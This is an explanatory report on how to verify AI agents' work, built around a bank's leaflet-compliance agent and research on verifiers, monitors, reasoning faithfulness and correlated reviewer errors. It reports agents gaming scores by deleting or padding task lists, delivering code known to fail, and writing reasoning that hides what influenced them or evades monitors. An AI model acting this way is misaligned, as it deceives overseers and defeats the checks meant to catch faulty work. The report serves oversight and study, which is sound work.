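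Ordinary tests can be just as weak. In another task, an agent wrote a fast program for a standard matrix calculation and got full marks from a benchmark whose accuracy tests used only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program's answer broke a condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The input was extreme, with entries that differed by more than 23 orders of magnitude, so the failure may have been closer to an ordinary bug than to reward hacking. But the agent's own later testing had also found a failure, and the agent delivered the program anyway.

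The bank can borrow the critic's method before it relies on a criterion. Somebody should try to write one leaflet that breaks the rule but meets the criterion, and another that obeys the rule but fails the criterion. "The leaflet mentions conditions" is too weak, because "Terms apply" satisfies it. "The leaflet contains the words 'twelve months'" is too strict, because a leaflet that says "for the first year" would fail. Agent-as-a-Verifier also made errors of the strict kind, such as rejecting a correct video-processing program for using a standard part of Python because the task had named only three other libraries.

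### Invented criteria

If the reviewing model writes its own criteria, it may add some that nobody asked for. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls these phantom criteria. One task was to find a live music event on one website and songs by its artists on another. An early version of the paper's verifier also required ticket information and links to the event and the songs, so an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail.

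The same early version wrote the criteria and scored them in a single step. It tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met, which is worse for the bank, because a compliance agent that wrote its criteria after reading the leaflet could approve almost anything. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the model write the criteria from the task alone. They also stopped the verifier from penalising one mistake several times. Otherwise, if the research agent took the wrong rate from a table, every later criterion that used the rate could fail too.

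The finished system, the Universal Verifier, judges whether agents have completed tasks on websites. On two sets of runs that people had labelled, it wrongly passed 1% and 8% of the failed runs. Two older verifiers wrongly passed 22–60% as released and 7–28% when they used the Universal Verifier's newer model, so part of the improvement came from the model. The Universal Verifier also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people considered successful.

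The bank has an easier job because its 25 rules rarely change. A compliance officer can write the criteria once and test them on old leaflets, and the agent then only has to apply them.

Written reasons can also help the people who check the verifier. In one of the two sets, the annotators first judged each run and then saw the Universal Verifier's reasons. They changed 34 of their verdicts, or 16.6%, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. But one described going back to the screenshots for a task about parcel drop-off points and realising that none of them showed the services the agent had listed. The services had sounded normal for the company, so the annotator had accepted them based on general knowledge.

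### Programmed checks and model judges

Some criteria can be checked without a model. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote programs to check whether agents had completed tasks in desktop applications such as spreadsheets and browsers. Out of 120 tasks, the programs agreed with human annotators on 113, and a language model judge agreed with them on 95.

The programs read the contents of the files, while the model worked from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, so this large difference doesn't show that programs judge better than models given the same evidence. If an agent types two entries into one cell instead of two adjacent cells, the screenshot may look right even though the file is wrong. A model that could open the file might well catch this. The comparison is a good reason for the bank to give its reviewer the leaflet's text and the original rate table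 instead of a picture or a summary.

The programs, which language models had written, also needed a lot of repair. Wei and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with a model's on 450 simple tasks. The two disagreed on 159, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with those verdicts from about 85% to 94%. The model judge agreed with the human verdicts on 95 of these tasks, or 79%, so the programs had only a modest lead before the repairs. A bank that writes a program to compare rates should expect mistakes at first, such as failing to recognise "4.00%" as 4%.

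### A test on bankers' documents

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to compliance review. Agents had produced spreadsheets, presentations and reports for 24 investment-banking tasks, each with between 67 and 128 criteria. Two bankers judged all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. Dücker and colleagues then compared four AI verifiers with these verdicts. One was their own verifier, Gandalf, which opens the delivered files in their original formats and can run calculations on them.

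Gandalf's verdict was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria, while the two bankers disagreed with each other on 7.9%. Gandalf's error rate depended heavily on the kind of criterion.

| Kind of criterion | Leaflet example | Gandalf's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | The leaflet's 4% is the figure in the rate table | 4.8% |
| The required parts are there | The leaflet has a section on deposit protection | 4.9% |
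| A calculated figure is right | £5,000 earns £200 in the first year | 7.0% |
| Required disclosures are there and claims fit the analysis | The leaflet gives the twelve-month limit | 10.3% |
| Figures agree across documents | The leaflet, the terms and the website give the same rate | 15.4% |
| The presentation meets the specification | The limit is as prominent as the rate | 16.1% |

Inspecting the files helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the agent's trace recorded most of what the agent had written into them. A verifier that read only the trace had an error rate of 11.1%. The benefit was clearer in a second test, on personal errands such as booking and messaging, where a verifier that worked from text extracted from the files was wrong on 21.8% of the criteria, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf.

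The paper's overall scores imply that Gandalf caught about 87% of the unmet criteria and wrongly reported about 7% of the met ones as unmet. These rates are good for a single criterion, but false alarms add up over many. If the bank splits its 25 rules into five criteria each, a fully compliant leaflet would get about nine false alarms (7% of 125). A program that fails the leaflet whenever one criterion fails would reject nearly every leaflet, compliant or not. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant leaflet would pass all 125 criteria only 28% of the time, if the errors are independent.

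Agent-as-a-Verifier reduces this problem by accepting a fail only on conclusive evidence, such as a counterexample anyone can rerun. The bank could similarly use programs to check figures and required wording, where false alarms should be rare, and send the model's other fails to a compliance officer with the passages attached. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's model fees came to $9.81 for all 24 tasks, or about 41 cents per task of roughly a hundred criteria. Giving it 16 criteria at a time instead of 64 improved its accuracy slightly and cost about 2.6 times as much, but batches smaller than 16 brought no further gain.

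Dücker and colleagues developed both Gandalf and the benchmark, so the comparison with other verifiers should be read with some caution. Investment-banking files also differ from savings leaflets, so the results may not carry over. Still, the benchmark provides much better evidence than a survey in which compliance officers report that AI review works well, because the people answering can't know about the faults their system missed. If the company running the survey sells compliance software, it also has an interest in the result, and it chooses the questions, the sample and whether to publish. A survey can show how many firms have bought these tools, but a bank that wants to know what they catch should ask the vendor for results on documents with known errors.

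### Rules that need judgement

Suppose rule 20 forbids leaflets that mislead customers. The bank could split the rule into criteria about type size, the position of the conditions and the use of typical balances in examples. A leaflet could meet all of these criteria and still mislead, for example with the headline "Watch your savings grow for years" above a 4% rate and the twelve-month limit correctly printed underneath. If the drafting agent receives the criteria, such leaflets may become more common, because the agent can meet each one without checking what a customer would understand.

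We can learn little about rules like this from results for programmed checks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had at least one criterion their programs could not fully check. In a drawing application, for example, a program could find the boxes and the arrow but had trouble determining whether the arrow visibly joined the right two boxes.

People can disagree even when they have detailed criteria. Rosset and colleagues' annotators judged whether each agent had worked well overall, and also scored its work criterion by criterion. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.45 for the overall judgement and 0.36 when the researchers converted the scores to a pass or fail. The choice of cut-off may explain part of the difference, but the annotators evidently still had to use their own judgement when applying the criteria.

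Longer guidance may not help much. Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf's verdicts with and without written advice on banking conventions. With the advice, Gandalf caught slightly more unmet criteria but also raised more false alarms, and its overall accuracy did not clearly change. Many of the criteria already included the expected answer, so advice might matter more for a rule as vague as rule 20.

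A concrete question may work better. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent refine their verifier's instructions, and asking whether the user would call the result useful worked better than telling the verifier to be reasonable about minor issues. For rule 20, the bank could show the leaflet alone to several people, or at least to an agent that has seen nothing else, and ask how much £5,000 would earn over two years. If they answer £408 and the account's terms give £252, the leaflet is misleading, even if it meets every item on the checklist.

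Some cases will remain open after that. The agent should then return "not verified", quote the passages for and against compliance, and leave the decision to a named compliance officer. The bank should count these verdicts. If they cover half the rules, the officer is doing most of the review herself, and the bank needs to find out whether the agent lacks evidence or the criteria are too vague to apply.

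## Checking steps that left no usable record

The bank can require the compliance agent to quote a passage supporting every verdict only if the bank controls the agent's instructions. If the bank rents the agent from a vendor, or its own software deleted the trace, it has to judge the review from whatever remains.

### Four levels of visibility

Each row of the table adds to what the rows above it allow.

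| What remains | What the bank can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet and "approved" | Whether the leaflet is right, by comparing it with the 40 sources | Whether the agent read anything |
| A summary of the review as well | Whether the passages it quotes exist and support its claims | Whether the agent did the work it describes |
| An action log without reasoning | Which sources and rules reached the agent | Whether what it read affected the verdict |
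| An action log with stated reasoning | Which points the agent wrote down, such as the twelve-month limit | Whether those points produced the verdict |

The bank can learn a lot about the leaflet from the output alone, but very little about the review. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows why, using a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In three scripted runs on the same six orders, the score was 100% although only half of the orders were right. One agent had made honest mistakes, another had marked three orders complete without checking them, and the third had deleted three unfinished orders from its list.

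The agent that deleted the orders wrote a true report, while the honest agent's report overstated its accuracy. A compliance agent could drop its ten hardest rules and truthfully report that the leaflet meets every rule left on its list. A summary helps only if the bank checks it against the bank's own list of 25 rules.

### When part of the record is missing

Most reviewers in a chain see a shortened record of the earlier steps. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how much this affects their verdicts. They used 2,203 cases from four collections of agent work with known correct verdicts. Seven models judged each case three times, first from the original record, then with part of it hidden, and then with the hidden part restored. The agent's work and the reviewer's instructions stayed the same throughout.

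The table shows what happened to verdicts that had been correct with the original record. The figures are rounded.

| What the reviewer saw | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | Became "no verdict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tool calls merged into one action | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Part of the work behind a hand-off to another agent | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% |
| A marker in place of the earlier history | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

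The reviewer's instructions made a large difference when tool calls were merged. Reviewers told to judge the record directly lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, nearly all by switching to a wrong one. Reviewers told to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, but only 10.6% became wrong and the rest became abstentions. The bank should prefer reviewers that check sufficiency first, despite their higher total loss, because "not verified" is often the right answer when evidence is missing.

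Hiding evidence also made reviewers more lenient. In the two collections with verdicts equivalent to pass and fail, direct reviewers approved 41.3% of the faulty runs they had rejected when they saw the original record. They changed a correct pass to a fail only 6.6% of the time. This makes sense if a fault shows up in just a few lines, because hiding those lines leaves mostly sound work visible. The rule about evidence reduced the wrong approvals to 29.4%.

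Reviewers who could ask for the hidden part did so in only 37.4% of cases, and they still approved 26.2% of the faulty runs they had previously rejected. Having a model reconsider its verdict without new evidence made the verdicts worse overall. It corrected 8.7% of the verdicts that were wrong or missing, but turned 28.5% of the correct ones into errors or abstentions.

Restoring the hidden part recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models and two collections, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared this with weaker remedies:

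| Remedy | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| Ask again with the same shortened record | 22.5–33.1% |
| Restore the names and order of the actions, without their contents | 34.0–53.9% |
| Restore everything | 73.6–82.5% |

The first row suggests that some of the losses came from unstable verdicts rather than missing evidence. The second points to the risk of keeping sparse logs. A record that the agent opened source 12 is better than nothing, but a reviewer needs the text the agent got back.

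These rates may not carry over to the bank's chain. The researchers hid parts of finished records by a fixed procedure, and no agent summarized what was missing. A real summary would keep some of the details but might also add false ones, so it could do better or worse than a marker.

### What an action log adds

Kezendirane defined three views for a monitor, a model that reads another agent's work and flags misbehaviour. The first view contained the task and the final report. The second added the full log of actions and results. The third also included a list of changes that a program derived from the log, such as which required orders the agent had removed. The published results cover only the two views with the log, so they can't show how much better a monitor does with a log than with the report alone.

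More evidence doesn't always produce a better verdict. The table covers 60 runs by a small agent, including 14 in which it tried to inflate its score with a known trick and 35 in which it failed honestly. Both models had the same instructions.

| Monitor | View | Tricks caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log and list of changes | 13 | 20 |
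| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Log and list of changes | 6 | 1 |
| Program with two rules | Log | 14 | 1 |

With the list of changes, the smaller model flagged more of everything and Gemini missed more tricks. The simple program did best because its rules described exactly the two tricks in the test. For the leaflet, such a program could flag any run in which the agent approved a rule without opening it.

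The program missed a trick its rules did not cover, in which the agent added easy extra orders to its list to raise the share completed. Gemini also missed it, flagging none of 30 scripted runs even though it usually described the extra orders correctly. The smaller model, working from the log, flagged all 30, but its explanations described things that had not happened. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 14 real attempts, all in one artificial task. Even with a complete log, a bank still needs to test whether its monitor can recognise a bad review in it.

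### Whether stated reasoning can fill the gap

A model's stated reasoning is useful when other evidence is missing, since it might show that the agent noticed the twelve-month limit and dismissed it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors on 13 tests and found that, in almost every setting, those that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. It is harder to establish whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

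*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

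*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the suggested answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

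The kind of hint mattered as much as the model. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The second kind closely resembles a note reading "rate: 4% (verified)". A compliance agent could accept the rate because of the note and then write reasoning that never mentions it.

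These rates depend heavily on the measurement method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier test, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some models may also have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make their reasoning look less faithful than it was.

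By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that nobody asked the models to list their influences in the answer. Either way, a bank that receives only the vendor's paragraph of reasons misses most of these admissions.

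Asking the agent afterwards may help a little. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's new reasoning than when they saw only its new answers.

Tests with hints look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

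gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is the share of errors removed, 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so explanations do contain information about how a model decides. But 5–15% of them, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not intervening, but its answer was to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

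The bank can use the same idea without seeing any reasoning. If the vendor's agent fails a leaflet "because the twelve-month limit is missing", the bank can add the limit, change nothing else and send the leaflet back. If the agent fails it again for the same reason, the explanation was wrong.

Tests based on hints and predictions don't cover every kind of unfaithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds and concludes that no single test catches them all. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to generate the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

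A model can also reason sincerely about the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced its assigned task with a safety evaluation. A reader would have needed the original instruction to notice the switch.

The newest models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, an instruction a compliance agent normally doesn't receive. The bank's more immediate problem is access to the raw reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold it, including the risk that competitors will train on it, and Davies and Bearman recommend opening it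 only to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers.

If the bank gets to read the reasoning, it should use it mainly to find faults. A line such as "no time limit given, but terms apply" is good grounds for reopening the review. The bank would still need to verify a claim such as "all conditions checked."

### Methods that need no trace

*Redo a sample.* A compliance officer can check some of the leaflet's statements against the sources herself, without first seeing the agent's verdict. She should choose them at random, or the check may cover only the easy ones. If three of the 60 statements are false, a random sample of 20 will miss all three 29% of the time:

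(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.29

Checking only a sample of the statements in one leaflet is therefore unreliable, but the officer can pool samples from many leaflets to estimate the overall error rate. If the officer checks 100 random statements and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

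To judge the review itself, she should redo whole leaflets from before and after it. Suppose again that 30% of drafts break a rule. Among 40 approved leaflets, she would find about three faulty ones if the agent is as good as check A in the earlier comparison, and about 11 if it is as weak as check B. Forty unreviewed drafts would contain about 12. Finding 11 would therefore mean the review was doing almost nothing, whatever the vendor's reports look like.

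*Recomputing figures from the original sources.* The officer can check a calculated figure without the drafting agent's trace. Suppose the leaflet says the account pays "four times the average rate", and the sources give 4% for the account and 1.1% for the average. Dividing 4 by 1.1 gives about 3.6, so the claim is wrong. The officer should take both numbers from the original documents, not from the research notes.

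The bank can check a step by sending known cases through it, such as planted errors and matched pairs. This works on a rented agent as well as on the bank's own. The bank should mix these cases with ordinary work and keep sending them, because a vendor can change its model or instructions without telling anyone.

The officer can compare repeated runs. If the agent approves the leaflet three times and fails it twice, at least two of the five verdicts are wrong, and the officer should start with the reasons for the fails. Agreement between the runs is much harder to interpret.

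Take an agent as good as check A, where the chance of a fault after one pass is 8.3%. What five passes in a row add depends on why the agent misses faults:

| Why the agent misses 20% of faulty leaflets | Chance of a fault after five passes |
|---|---|
| Its mistakes are random, so each run is a fresh chance to catch the fault | 0.02% |
| Some faults are invisible to it, so it repeats the same verdict every time | 8.3% |

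In the second row, the bank has learned nothing from the four extra runs. An agent without the sources falls in that row when checking the twelve-month limit, however often it runs. The bank can find out which row is closer to the truth by sending the same faulty leaflets through several times. If the agent always misses the same ones, agreement between its runs is very weak evidence that a leaflet is correct. A vendor can also set its model to give nearly identical answers to identical inputs, and then the runs will agree whether or not they are right.

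### What a vendor can prove

A vendor that won't reveal how its agent works may still offer proof that the agent ran. Three techniques can support that claim, and each requires the bank to trust something different.

A signed log can expose later changes to the record. The vendor's software hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash from that point on. The vendor signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The bank has to receive each signed hash as soon as it is signed and keep its own copy, because otherwise the vendor could change an old entry, recompute the later hashes and sign the result. If the vendor rewrites the log after a complaint, the new version won't match the bank's copy. The vendor can still sign a false entry or leave out an action before it signs.

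Attested hardware provides evidence of which software ran. The processor runs the agent in a protected area, computes a hash of the software loaded there, and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. The bank compares this hash with the hash of a version that an auditor has examined. The bank no longer has to take the vendor's word, but it has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. If the agent calls an outside search service, the attestation doesn't cover what that service did.

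With a cryptographic proof, the bank doesn't have to trust the hardware either. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. After the model reviews the leaflet, the vendor produces a mathematical proof that this model computed the verdict from this input. The bank can verify the proof without seeing the model, and would discover if the vendor had substituted a cheaper one. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so this option is expensive for large models.

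None of this shows that the review was sound. An agent that approves every leaflet can still produce a valid signature, attestation and proof, because these describe the computation and not its quality. In Kezendirane's experiment, a program labeled the runs by replaying each agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the task and requiring every result, and a hash of the final state, to match. Runs in which agents inflated their scores also passed this test, because their logs accurately recorded what the agents had done.

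Proof of computation is more useful when combined with tests. If the bank has measured the agent's catch rate on known cases, an attestation can show that the same model reviewed this leaflet with the same instructions, so the bank knows the measured rate applies to the current version. Hashes of the inputs would also show which documents the vendor's software gave the agent. The bank could then confirm that the agent received this year's rate table, but not that the agent used it.

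## Adding a second reviewer, human or AI

Even if the bank can't see how its compliance agent works, it can have a second reviewer check the same leaflet. How much this helps depends on how good the second reviewer is and whether it misses the same errors as the agent.

### How many errors two reviewers miss

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of all errors.

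In practice some errors are hard for everyone, so the misses are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, which works for any two reviewers. If *p₁* and *p₂* are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

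The formula can be derived by scoring each reviewer 1 for every error missed and 0 for every error caught. A reviewer's average score is the miss rate *p*, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)). The product of the two reviewers' scores for an error is 1 only if both missed it, so the average product is the share of errors that both miss. The covariance is that share minus *p₁p₂*, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. The share that both miss is therefore *p₁p₂* plus the correlation times the product of the standard deviations. When both miss rates are 30%, the standard deviations multiply to 0.21, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%.

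| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

These figures assume that the bank acts on an error if either reviewer reports it. This rule causes more false alarms than using one reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly reports 5% of sound statements, together they could report up to 10%. Acting only when both reviewers agree would reduce false alarms, but if the reviewers miss errors independently, it would catch only 49% of errors, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

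### How similar language models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

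Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, stood out because they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A bank that hires two vendors may therefore get two reviewers that make nearly the same mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how such similarity affects judging by having models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.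 The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) later measured this correlation across 15 recent models and found averages of 0.40–0.53 between models of the same family and 0.38–0.46 between models of different families. The 0.5 in the example above is therefore a little high for two different models.

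Chen then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that some errors would escape any panel of current models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

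effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine AI judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But human annotators were worth 4.0–5.8 independent votes, which suggests that their mistakes were more varied than the models'.

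### Why AI reviewers fail together

Two models trained on similar data may both have learned the same out-of-date deposit-protection limit and approve it. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models that shared a developer or a basic design. Those features don't explain why accurate models from different companies also agree. Similar training data is a plausible reason, but the study didn't test it.

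*The reviewers receive the same summary.* Suppose two reviewers work from the research notes, and about 18% of the leaflet's errors are impossible to detect from those notes. Each reviewer independently misses 15% of the other errors. Overall, each misses about 30% of the errors, and 19.5% are missed by both, which gives their misses a correlation of 0.5. This correlation comes entirely from the shared input, so choosing a different model would not reduce it.

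Seeing an earlier score can sway a second reviewer, just as a "verified" label can. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached random low scores to 20 texts as if an earlier judge had given them, and seven of eight models then marked the texts lower. When they told GPT-4.1 to analyse one of the texts step by step before scoring it, the effect grew by almost half.

A better fix is to change what the reviewer sees. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, reorders the work so that the model judges first, without the earlier score. The paper also notes that a fixed rule elsewhere in the system often uses the same score. The rule may then produce the same decision whatever the second reviewer concludes.

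*A model may favour its own writing.* If the same model drafts and reviews the leaflet, it may be too generous. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds the bias when judges work from detailed criteria, and finds it stronger when a model recognises its own text. But in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models showed little or no bias when deciding whether to accept a correction that a program had verified. For the leaflet, self-preference is probably a minor concern when the agent compares figures with the rate table, and a larger one when it decides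 whether the wording could mislead.

### Which differences help

The easiest way to make a second AI reviewer differ from the first is to use a model from another family, but the benefit is modest. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

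This follows from the formula. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second reviewer that misses 20% cuts that share to 12.6%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so the bank should test the pair it intends to use instead of relying on the vendors' names.

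*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared pairs of reviewers on 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the documents, caught 64 errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. In the documents where both could be compared, which contained 145 errors, the GPT-5.4 pair caught 76 and the mixed pair caught 82. Much of the gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

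The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The documents were in Korean, and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English. Among single reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

Giving reviewers different evidence can matter much more. In the shared-summary example, giving the 40 sources to just one reviewer would cut the share of errors both miss from 19.5% to 4.5%, even if both reviewers ran on the same model. This assumes that the reviewer with the sources catches the newly detectable errors as often as it catches other errors, which is optimistic because AI reviewers are poor at noticing omissions. But even a much smaller improvement would exceed the usual gain from using a different model family.

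Checking with a different method helps for the same reason. A program that compares every figure in the leaflet with the rate table checks a familiar-looking number the same way as any other. Listing the conditions from the sources first, as in the review of rule 9, can expose omissions that an ordinary read-through misses.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The bank can also use two reviews of the same leaflet to estimate how many errors remain, without planting any. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common.

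| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 8 | 4 |
| First reviewer missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all errors, its 10 finds imply a total of 15. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so one remains. In general:

total errors = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds / finds in common

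*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to a count of fish in Denmark's Limfjord in 1896. The method works like Mills's estimate from planted errors, but uses the first reviewer's finds in place of the planted ones. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two people inspecting software in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999) and got the best results from Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples and gives a total of 14.9 errors here. The result is sensitive to the overlap. With 6 errors in common instead of 8, the basic formula gives a total of 20, with 4 still unfound.

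Correlated misses make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap between the reviewers' finds. Suppose there are 100 errors and two reviewers each catch 70. If their misses are independent, they catch 49 of the same errors on average, and the formula gives 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 59.5 of the same errors on average, and the formula gives about 82. Together they have found 80.5, so the bank would estimate that about two errors remained when there were nearly 20.

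The planted errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?* allow a test of the capture-recapture formula on real reviews. In the mixed pair, Opus caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates 102 errors in total, which would leave 17 unfound. There were actually 150, so 65 were unfound. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found the same problem in human inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no capture-recapture method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

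The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A program that checks figures and a person who looks for missing conditions may find none of the same errors, and the formula then divides by zero. The bank should apply the formula only to errors that both reviewers were looking for. If the estimate for those errors is high, the bank has good reason to review the leaflet again, but a low estimate is weak grounds for releasing it.

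Gorbett and colleagues describe another way to detect shared errors without an answer key. The bank gives both reviewers a statement and its opposite, such as "the rate ends after twelve months" and "the rate continues after twelve months". If both reviewers accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. If both accept only the false one, their agreement looks like a correct verdict, so this method also gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

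### People overseeing agents

Human reviewers also miss many errors. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average. Two experiments from 2026 involved reviewing an AI agent's work.

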